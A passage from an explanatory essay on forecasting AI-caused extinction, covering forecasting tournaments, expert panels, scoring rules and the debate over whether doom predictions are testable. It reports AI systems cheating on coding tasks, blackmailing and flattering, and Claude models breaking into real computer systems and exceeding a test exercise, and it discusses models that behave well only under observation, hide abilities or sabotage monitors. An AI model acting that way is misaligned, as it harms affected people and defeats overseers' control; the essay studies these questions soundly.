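| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better, but still not well. The four outcomes favour their view of AI progress, but the outcomes are not independent, because the same run of progress produced them all. The combined likelihood ratio is therefore much smaller than the product of the four ratios, which is about 65 to 1. The Olympiad result alone gives less than 4 to 1.

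Expecting fast progress made the experts less accurate than the superforecasters on other questions. The experts had forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters had said $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air that year by a factor of 60, compared with a factor of 32 for the superforecasters.

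Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. This undercuts the argument in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that domain experts usually forecast less well, so anyone who gives these numbers any weight should prefer the superforecasters'.

Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. Predicting no change has also been right about human extinction so far, but it would be right until the extinction happened, so that record is weak evidence that the rule is reliable.

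The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Taking the median reduces errors that point in different directions, but it can't remove an error that most forecasters share. On AI progress, most forecasters were wrong in the same direction.

The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to learn whose extinction forecasts to trust by checking who did best on the short-range questions. It found almost no correlation between accuracy on those questions and views on long-term risks. The results therefore give no reason to prefer either 3% or 0.38%. However, 38 questions is a small sample, and the next large batch will not have answers until 2030. One question in that batch is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

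The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but they didn't necessarily underestimate the danger. Someone can be wrong about how soon AI will become very capable and still be right about whether very capable AI would kill everyone. To find out how much a mistake about speed matters, we need forecasts that treat the two questions separately.

### The 2026 expert panel

The institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members include AI scientists, economists, people from industry and superforecasters. In its ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population died within five years. They gave one estimate for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another for a world where it matches or surpasses the best people at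 mental and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the experts' medians:

| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures aren't comparable with the tournament's 3%. A disaster that kills 10% of humanity is much easier to bring about than one that kills everybody, and the 10% forecast applies only if progress is rapid.

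The table does show how much a mistake about the speed of progress would matter. Suppose its two worlds are the only possibilities and a forecaster raises her probability of rapid progress from 20% to 60%. Her forecast of a catastrophe by 2100 rises from 3.6% to 6.8%, so even a very large mistake about speed doesn't quite double it. The rest of her forecast depends on what she thinks powerful AI would do, and scores on mathematics tests are weak evidence about that.

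Superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% among experts and 35% among the public. Panelists disagreed more about whether harm would grow to the scale of a global catastrophe. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before that happened.

The eighth wave, held in April and May, provides some evidence that experts and superforecasters can converge. Panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 264 of them had also answered this question in the first wave, nine months earlier. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89,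 which halved the gap between them. Both groups had seen AI improve over those nine months, but neither had seen an outcome that could bring their extinction forecasts together.

The panel may still be underestimating progress. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

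The institute's summaries do not include a response rate for either wave or the number of participants in the ninth. The comparison also covers only the 264 people who stayed on the panel, and those who dropped out may have thought differently.

### Larger surveys of AI researchers

A survey can reach far more researchers than a tournament, but most of them may not reply. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports forecasts collected in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Half of those who answered the question gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, about 20,000 people were invited, so about 14% responded.

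With a response rate that low, the answers alone can't establish what most researchers thought. If half of the 14% gave 5% or more, that is about 7% of everyone invited, and the full share could be anywhere from 7% to 93%, depending on what the other 86% would have said. Neither extreme is likely. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers did not reveal the topic in the invitation, paid people to take part and sent many reminders, so that researchers worried about AI would not be especially likely to respond. But people could still drop out once they saw the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, did so because he thought the questions presupposed the viewpoint of people who fear extinction.

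The wording of a question can also change how worried researchers appear. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which researchers wrote about their worries in their own words. Only 3% were most worried about existential risk, and it was not among the ten most common concerns. This is consistent with the 2023 result, because a researcher can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about misinformation or job losses, which they consider far more likely.

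*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. The same questions about who was invited and who replied apply to this survey. Wanting to slow down is also an opinion about policy, and people who share it can disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe. A researcher who puts the probability of extinction at 1% may want to stop, while one who puts it at 20% may think stopping would only let a less careful company take the lead.

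### Narayanan and Kapoor's objections

Shendruk complained that Hubinger's 10% estimate "sounds scientific". Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this complaint more fully. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that all three fail for extinction by AI.

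One way to estimate a risk is by induction from past cases. Insurers do this with drivers, and choosing a different set of past accidents might change their estimate by about 20%. For AI, choosing a different reference class can change the estimate more than a thousandfold, as Freitas-Groff's table showed.

A probability can also be deduced from a theory. In a story by Conan Doyle, Sherlock Holmes says that the chance of catching a suspect is exactly two-thirds. He can be this precise because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, and the rest of the man's behaviour is predictable. Astronomers can be nearly as precise about asteroids. But no theory predicts what AI companies and governments will do, let alone what a machine that nobody has built will do.

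That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They looked at the reasons tournament participants gave for their forecasts and found mostly speculation, in which they see no special knowledge. For example, an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and kill everyone by accident, or it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

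They also suspect that the numbers are too high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Both effects are plausible, but some people who think AI is very dangerous presumably refuse to work on it, which would push researchers' estimates down. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low because they think people who want costly restrictions must justify their numbers to the public. That argument is about how much evidence a government needs, and someone who only wants to know how probable extinction is has to consider errors in both directions.

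Forecasters reply that people who refuse to give a number still have to judge the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which compares the risk with restrictions to the risk without them. A reader of their essay asked how they could know this if the risk is so hard to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor also call a p(doom) of 15% about a thousand times too high to count as "techno-optimist", so they seem to have a figure near 0.015% in mind.

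Numbers also make it easier to catch contradictions. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million and the chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate of extinction to one in 1,000. These numbers can't all be right, because the attack scenario alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times her total. The contradiction would have been hard to notice if she had said only that extinction was "very unlikely" and that an attack would worry her.

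This is a good reason for people to state their credences, but not for a government to trust any particular one, because a set of beliefs can be consistent and still be far from the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting as research, and they welcome forecasts of things like AI's effects on jobs, where a forecaster can build a relevant track record.

### How long would it take to expose a bad forecaster?

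People trust a forecaster who has called many elections correctly, even if she can't explain how she does it. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an ordinary forecasting record is almost no evidence of skill at estimating very small probabilities.

They imagine two forecasters. F always gives the true probability of an event. G does too, except that she never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They ask how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95% chance of a better score than G.

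The worth of expert forecasts of AI extinction depends on how we score them. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), and lower is better. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts under the log score and a trillion under the Brier score.

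But they assume that F and G answer different questions, so one of them may get easier questions or luckier outcomes. If both answer the same questions, their scores are identical whenever the true probability is at least 1%, so luck on those questions cancels out and only the questions below 1% affect the comparison.

Let p be the true probability and ε be G's minimum of 0.01. When p is below ε and the event doesn't happen, F's log score is better by about ε − p. When the event does happen, F's score is worse by ln(ε/p). Averaged over all questions, including those where the scores are the same, F's advantage per question is:

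mean = ∫₀^ε [p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))] dp ≈ −ε²/4 + ε²/2 = ε²/4

variance ≈ ∫₀^ε p [ln(p/ε)]² dp = ε²/4

After N questions, F's expected lead is N times the mean, and its standard deviation is the square root of N times the variance. By the usual normal approximation, F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations:

N = 1.645² × variance / mean² ≈ 2.71 × (ε²/4) / (ε⁴/16) ≈ 10.8/ε² ≈ 108,000

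Under the Brier score, the mean advantage is ε³/3 and the variance is about ε⁴/3:

N ≈ 2.71 × (ε⁴/3) / (ε⁶/9) ≈ 8.1/ε² ≈ 81,000

Either rule therefore requires roughly 100,000 questions, which is far below Narayanan and Kapoor's figures but still far too many to be practical. Someone who answered ten questions a day would need about thirty years, and the tournament has settled only 38 questions so far. So many are needed because only 1,080 of about 108,000 questions would have a true probability below 1%, and only about five of those events would happen. The normal approximation is rough with so few events, but a more exact calculation wouldn't make the method practical.

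A test using only unlikely events would work faster. By the rule of three, if G gave 1% to 300 independent events and none happened, we could reasonably conclude that her forecasts were too high. But testing a forecaster who never went below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such questions. Even then, it would be unclear whether skill at judging rare floods or bankruptcies carries over to judging extinction by AI.

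Underestimating a small probability is much easier to catch than overestimating it. If an event with a true probability of 1% happens, a forecaster who gave it one in a million gets a log score 9.2 points worse than one who gave it 1%. If a one-in-a-million event doesn't happen, a forecaster who rounded its probability up to 1% loses only about 0.01 points. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that an unsure forecaster has an incentive to report the higher end of her range.

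The log score rewards her for reporting her average. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 10%. Her best report is about 1%, a hundred times the value she considers most likely. That is also the right figure for an expected-value calculation, for the same reason that the average was right in the two-step example from *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. The incentive is a problem mainly for readers who think "1%" is her most likely value.

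### Belief and Plausibility

A single number can't show whether a forecaster has strong evidence on both sides or hardly any evidence. Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes reporting two more numbers.

He uses the example of a six-sided die. You have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. How likely is a star on the next roll?

- Only one side is known to have a star, so the evidence for a star amounts to 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief.
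- Only two sides are known to be blank, so up to four could have stars. This gives 4/6, which he calls Plausibility.
- One of the three visible sides has a star, so a reasonable estimate of the probability is 1/3.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three unseen sides. If you had seen all six, the three numbers would be the same.

For AI, Lohn would have each expert divide a total of 1 between certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there won't be (N), and ignorance (I). He writes this as a triplet, [C, N, I]. For the die it is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The other quantities follow from it:

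Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

Probability = C / (C + N)

Two experts who both put the probability of catastrophe at 25% can therefore mean very different things. One might have the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0], which assigns nothing to ignorance and gives a Plausibility of 25%. Another might have [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which means she has almost no evidence either way and gives a Plausibility of 99.7%. Lohn shows that even the sceptical and concerned groups from the follow-up study, with probabilities of 0.1% and 25%, could have had exactly the same Belief. The sceptics' triplet might be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe. Nobody asked the two groups whether this was their view, and Lohn doubts that it was.

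What an expert means by the percentage she doesn't assign to catastrophe matters even more when an analyst combines several experts' forecasts. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. The combined forecast depends on whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or certainty of safety, and on how the analyst treats any conflict between the experts. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and scales up the rest, whereas Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

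| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |

In the top row, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, so combining their evidence raises the Belief. The combined ignorance is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, which leaves a Belief of 0.32. In the Dempster row, each expert has mostly evidence of safety, so the combined Belief is lower than either expert's own. Both rules assume the experts have separate evidence, but AI researchers mostly read the same papers. For people who share their evidence, Lohn recommends a different method that works more like an average.

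Lohn admits that these rules can give strange results and that his numbers are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable". When ignorance is very high, tiny changes in the evidence also have enormous effects on the probability formula's result. For an expert with the triplet [0.001, 0.001, 0.998], the formula gives a probability of 50%, and another 0.002 of evidence for safety halves it to 25%. For someone completely ignorant, the formula becomes 0 divided by 0. It also isn't clear what a government should do with a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%, since an expected-value calculation needs one number.

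His practical advice is more modest and easier to accept. He wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask separately how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and that it won't. An official would learn more from Hubinger's and Turner's answers to those questions than from their two percentages.

### Dark speculation

To estimate either probability or Plausibility, people have to know what they are estimating. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) think the bigger problem with AI is that nobody has imagined many of the ways it could cause a disaster. Weinberg had the same worry about lists of reactor failures. Carpenter and colleagues propose that writers keep inventing detailed catastrophes and that insurance underwriters, who price risk, estimate how likely and how costly each one is.

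They take their model from an exercise under a federal terrorism insurance programme in the United States. The government asked insurers to imagine that a car bomb containing radioactive caesium had exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. It specified the amount of explosive, the wind speed and the suburbs that the contamination would reach. No such attack has ever happened, but the details let insurers work out which of their customers were in the affected area and how much they would have to pay out.

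For AI, an agency would write a scenario and send it to a group of underwriters, who would estimate its probability and the losses it would cause while also following real events. The agency would combine their estimates with what it already knew, publish the result and write another scenario. Each round would let society take a previously unimagined event into account without waiting for it to happen.

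Suppose past AI accidents cost £10 million in an average year, and someone imagines a new kind of accident that would cost £1 trillion and has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening each year. The new kind adds £100 million to the expected yearly loss, so an analyst who used only past accidents would miss ten-elevenths of the total.

Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to calm some fears too, because a vague worry may seem less likely when someone has to specify each step. The experiments Yudkowsky described suggest that specifying the steps could instead make the worry seem more likely, since people often rate a story as more probable when it has more detail. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers to work independently of the underwriters. This would stop the writers from adjusting their stories to suit the estimates, but it wouldn't stop the underwriters from finding a well-written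 story too convincing.

The Atlanta exercise is also a weaker precedent than it seems, because its questions to insurers were mainly about losses, which they can estimate from property values and medical costs. The probability of an attack is harder to estimate, and for extinction by AI, the probability is almost the only thing in dispute, since extinction means that everyone dies. Underwriters are good at pricing fires and storms because they see thousands of claims, but they have never seen a claim for an AI catastrophe.

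## Can a prediction of extinction be tested before the event?

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that there are no comparable predictions to check a p(doom) against. But many of those who expect AI to kill everyone have a theory about how machines learn and what they will want, and a theory can have testable consequences long before the disaster it predicts.

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. Critics often call predictions of AI doom unfalsifiable, which can mean either that nothing could count against them or only that they are hard to check in time. Suppose a man believes that chatbots are secretly hostile, and takes every rude answer as a sign of hostility and every polite one as a sign of cunning. Nothing he sees could count against his belief. The claim that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2036 is falsifiable, because anyone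 alive in 2037 will know that it was false, but if it's true, people will find out too late.

Probability theory rules out the first man's way of reasoning. If H is the hypothesis and E is a possible observation, then:

P(H) = P(H | E) P(E) + P(H | not E) P(not E)

A person's credence before seeing a piece of evidence must equal the average of the credences he might have afterwards, weighted by how probable each result is. If a rude answer would raise his credence that someone is hostile, a polite answer must lower it, at least slightly. By the same rule, it is unfair to call believers' worry about extinction untestable if they have rightly become more worried because of how AI developed, since a different course of events would have made them less worried.

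### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers train an AI by repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it until its behaviour scores well. The book compares this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for having descendants and produced people who love ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can predict what a trained AI will want, just as nobody could easily have predicted a love of ice cream. They argue that once such an AI is more powerful than people, it will kill everyone as a side effect of getting what it wants.

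Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that the book contains almost no evidence for this. They aren't neutral, since they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose work, critics say, will destroy the world. But their demand is reasonable, because they ask only what the theory implies about the systems people have already trained, not for a hostile superintelligence as proof. If it implies nothing about those systems, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable". They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models or how easily developers would get such capable systems to behave in a friendly way, and then maintained that their theory had been compatible with both.

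The book's online appendix offers some evidence from existing models. It lists six kinds of bad behaviour, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks, extreme flattery and feeding users' delusions, which Yudkowsky and Soares think "alien drives" would produce. Barnett and colleagues answer that people do all these things too, so human-like drives explain the list better. An online commenter who signs as S.K. replies that some chatbots developed a fascination with spirals, which is hard to call human. This is a fairly ordinary scientific argument about which theory made the observations more probable, and it could hardly take place if one of the theories had no observable consequences.

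The charge that the theory makes no predictions about current AI systems is also in tension with another claim by Barnett and colleagues. They write that the theory "would most naturally predict" that people catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which rarely, if ever, happens. If so, the theory has made a prediction that failed. That would be a more serious fault than making none, provided the theory does predict plots by systems this weak.

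Supporters of the book say that its authors' predictions have come true. Duncan Sabien, who endorses the book's position, writes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had for years expected "emergent drives and deception and hacking and brittle proxies" from systems at about the present level. A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for what the developers want. A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues thinks this deserves little credit, because researchers had seen machines exploit badly chosen rewards long before. In a 1998 paper, for example, researchers rewarded a program for steering a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for steering away, so it rode in circles. A correct prediction supports a theory only to the extent that rival theories made the outcome less likely, and anyone who knew about the bicycle could have expected more such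 behaviour without believing that AI would kill people.

Some defenders say that an ending can be easier to predict than the path to it. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly do so within an hour. A beginner can be sure of losing to a chess program without foreseeing any of the moves. Both examples are sound, but people are confident about them because they have seen many atoms decay and many beginners lose. A good theory of the ending also usually implies something about what happens before it. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 2040 can predict where it will be in the sky tonight, and other astronomers can check.

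### The "one try" argument

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the decisive test can't come early. While AI is weak, a system that tries to take over will fail, and engineers can work out what went wrong and correct it. Once AI is strong enough, the attempt will succeed, and precautions will no longer help. Engineers can therefore test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, but those methods must work on stronger systems "on the first try".

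If this is right, good behaviour from weak systems is poor evidence of how strong ones will behave. S.K. notes that no known model could survive without people, so a model with hostile goals would gain nothing by attacking them. Similarly, a bank learns little about a clerk's honesty if he has never stolen from a vault he can't open.

Barnett and colleagues think AI will become safe in the way that cars and planes did. Companies release a version, watch what goes wrong and fix it in the next one. They say OpenAI's models became far more controllable through this process between GPT-1 and GPT-5, without anyone discovering a general solution. They also doubt there will be a sharp line between weak and strong systems. Microsoft is hard to shut down, but it can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, in which they can resist control in some circumstances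 but not in others, which would give people time to notice problems and correct course.

Gradual progress would help, but there would still be a first system that was able to win. If behaviour changes as slowly as ability does, tests on the system just before it are good evidence about how it will behave. But behaviour could change suddenly at that point because an attack would now work. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to captive dragons, which will be equally dangerous as adults whether they grew up quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues answer that nobody has raised a dragon, so the comparison is no evidence about whether slow growth would make them easier to tame.

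It is also possible for repair to work well on weak systems and still not be good enough for strong ones. Suppose each new generation of AI has a 10% chance of containing a serious fault that the tests miss. Over ten generations of weak systems, engineers should expect about one such fault. It does some damage, they fix it, and their record looks excellent. Now suppose that in stronger systems the same kind of fault would be fatal. The chance of at least one over the next five generations is:

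1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

Engineers would have to reduce the chance per generation to about 0.2% to bring the total chance over five generations below 1%. Barnett and colleagues might reply that the tests will improve with practice, or that most faults will remain repairable. Either could be true, but the record with weak systems doesn't show that either is.

AI companies have to rely on evidence from earlier systems in the meantime. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites the company's experience with previous models as one reason to think that its models have no severe, hidden misalignment, meaning aims or habits that their developers did not intend. The report also lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Yudkowsky and Soares would say that this limitation is the central problem.

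### Is "it will be fine" equally untested?

Some people who worry about AI say that falsifiability is symmetric. Suppose Ann expects AI progress to stall, Ben expects very capable AI that stays under control, and Cleo expects very capable AI that kills everyone. Rapid progress counts against Ann's view, but Ben and Cleo both expected it. If Ben and Cleo agree about everything that will happen before the extinction Cleo predicts, no evidence before then can favor either of their views, so it would be unfair to hold the lack of a test against Cleo alone.

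This is correct as a point about evidence, because an observation that is equally probable on both views can't support either. The two claims can still differ in what would refute them. An extinction caused by AI would refute Ben, but if Cleo gives no date, no number of years without one will refute her. If she does give a date, she may live to see her prediction fail, a risk Ben doesn't take.

Barnett and colleagues answer the symmetry argument without relying on falsifiability. They consider a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. He might be generous or he might be planning to poison everyone, and the cookies fit both explanations. But the second is implausible without specific evidence of a plot, and they say the same about the idea that friendly chatbots are hiding murderous aims.

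They are right about the colleague, but only because the base rate is very low, since people have eaten a great many cookies at work and almost never been poisoned. Superhuman AI has no agreed base rate, so their answer turns a dispute about testing back into a dispute about priors. Barnett and colleagues would base theirs on ordinary technologies, which mostly became safer, while others would base theirs on what humans did to less intelligent species.

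Being untestable is a bad reason to give a prediction of extinction a low probability. If nothing observed so far bears on the question, people should keep the probabilities they started with. Lack of evidence counts against a theory only if the theory implied that we would have the evidence by now. Being untestable is a much better reason to avoid near-certainty, since an untested argument has a real chance of containing a serious flaw.

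Optimists can also make their view untestable. One commenter on the essay complains that when researchers get a model to misbehave in an experiment, sceptics dismiss the set-up as artificial. Sometimes it is, but a sceptic who dismisses every such experiment and counts every polite chatbot as evidence of safety lets nothing count against their view, which is the same mistake made by the man who thought politeness was cunning.

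### How reassuring is good behaviour?

Suppose a woman has a 10% credence that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that this will happen if later, much stronger systems turn out to be unsafe, and not otherwise. She thinks that present models would behave well with a probability of 0.95 if later systems are going to be safe, and 0.8 if they aren't. She then observes that present models do behave well:

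P(unsafe | good) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.08 / 0.935 ≈ 8.6%

Her credence falls by only about 1.5 percentage points. If the models had behaved badly, it would have risen to 0.02 / 0.065, or about 31%. So her view was testable, but the result she expected could reassure her only a little.

The answer depends heavily on the 0.8. The table varies the 0.8 while keeping the 0.95 fixed, and also includes someone who starts at 90%.

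| Chance of good behaviour now if later systems will be unsafe | Starting at 10%, after good behaviour | Starting at 10%, after bad behaviour | Starting at 90%, after good behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 8.6% | 31% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 53% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 2.3% | 64% | 65% |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 68% | 32% |

Yudkowsky and Soares belong near the top of the table. They write that when a chatbot insists it is friendly, this is "just not very much evidence about its internal state", because its developers trained it until it said so. Barnett and colleagues belong further down, since they think that if the theory were true, we would already see AI systems plotting. Both sides can reason correctly about the same polite chatbot and reach very different credences, because they disagree about the figure in the first column.

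Whether 0.8 is reasonable depends partly on how training works. Barnett and colleagues say that the comparison with evolution is misleading and that upbringing is a better one. Evolution can act only on genes, which hold far less information than a brain and none of what it learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every connection in an artificial network. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. If training shapes motives this reliably, developers would be unlikely to get so much good behaviour from systems with bad motives, and 0.8 is too high. Another commenter on the essay replies that developers control the connections only indirectly, through fairly simple scoring rules that they choose largely by seeing what works. If so, training might produce good behaviour without determining the system's motives, and 0.8 could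 be about right or even too low.

Millions of people use chatbots every day without being attacked, but these observations don't settle the matter because they aren't independent. If they were, 20 of them, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.95, would bring the woman's credence down from 10% to about 0.4%. But if a model behaves well because it can't gain anything by behaving badly, it will do so in the thousandth conversation for the same reason as in the first. After a few polite conversations, another one is almost certain on either view. She would learn more from a different kind of test, such as one that gave the model a real opportunity to do harm. Even then, models often suspect that they are being tested, which weakens good behaviour as evidence because a badly motivated system might also behave well under observation.

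### What present models add

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* in August 2026. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was probably low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

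This was good news about July 2026, but it is weak evidence about later systems. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe won't cause one, whether or not its successors will be safe. Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore expect METR's finding as much as Barnett and colleagues would, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, as in the first row of the table. A finding that the models could cause a catastrophe but reliably didn't would have been much better evidence for the optimists.

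The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. The company removed nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions during its checks.

The argument that a model is safe because it is weak holds only while the model stays weak, and it depends on tests that can detect when that changes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Later that month, the blog post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities in this area were also becoming harder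 to measure. It said that Anthropic's best task-based tests for them had "saturated", meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure how capable they are.

There is also some evidence of bad behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 model to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. The institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

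Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests by an outside company. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up left them online. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

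Neither nine out of 43 nor four out of 481 million is the rate at which AI misbehaves in general. The first figure comes from a hacking exercise with an open connection to the internet. The second comes from an intentionally wide search that included many transcripts unrelated to hacking. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the first stage of that search, so the result is only as reliable as Claude's review.

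None of these incidents was an attempt to take over the world. How much they should change someone's estimate of the risk depends on how much more probable they are if later systems will be unsafe than if they will be safe. Someone who starts with a 10% probability that later systems will be unsafe, and thinks such incidents are twice as probable in that case, should raise the estimate to about 18%. The estimate should stay at 10% if they regard the incidents as ordinary faults of a new technology, equally likely either way.

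The incidents are better evidence about whether repair works. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in its documentation of earlier models but had not eliminated them. It also did not discover one of the break-ins, from January 2026, until August, because the first search had missed it. On the other hand, people did find the incidents and respond. Anthropic announced changes within about a month, and the institute no longer leaves internet access on by default in these tests. Barnett and colleagues can fairly cite this as iteration at work, though it worked because the models were too weak for a seven-month delay to be fatal.

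### What each side should count against itself

People can reinterpret almost any result after the event, so each side needs to say in advance what would change its mind. Someone who expects AI to cause extinction should become less confident if:

- models that could do serious harm, and have good reason to think nobody is watching, consistently don't do it;
- a safety method developed on weak models goes on working, unchanged, through several much stronger generations;
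- researchers learn to detect hidden aims inside a model, prove it by finding ones that other researchers have planted, and then find none in the strongest systems.

Someone who expects AI to be safe should become less confident if:

- models behave well where they are likely to be caught and badly where they aren't;
- developers repair a fault and it keeps coming back in a different form, or gets worse as models become more capable;
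- a model hides what it can do, or sabotages the people or programs monitoring it;
- behaviour changes abruptly from one generation to the next, in a way that tests on the earlier one gave no hint of.

Some of these tests would be hard to run. To find out what a model does with a real chance to cause harm, researchers have to give it that chance or build an imitation that the model can't tell from the real thing. The results wouldn't be conclusive either. A hostile system might pass because it is waiting for a better opportunity, and a system that fails because it is sloppy might never become dangerous.

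Such tests could still bring people closer together. Suppose Ben and Cleo choose a test in which current models take forbidden actions in a fifth of runs. Ben gives an 80% chance that the rate will at least halve in the next generation, and Cleo gives 40%. If it does, the odds shift towards Ben's view by a factor of two. If it doesn't, they shift towards Cleo's by a factor of three, because she gave that result 60% and he gave it 20%. An onlooker who gave Cleo's view a 10% chance would lower that to about 5% if the rate halved and raise it to 25% if it didn't. The tests have to take place while AI is still too weak to overpower humanity, so the number they can run depends on how soon stronger systems arrive.

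## How much weight should a small chance of extinction get?

Timothy Gowers thinks his fellow mathematicians should try to make AI safer. If they can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, "the expected number of lives saved is over eight million". About 8.2 billion people are alive, and 0.1% of that is 8.2 million.

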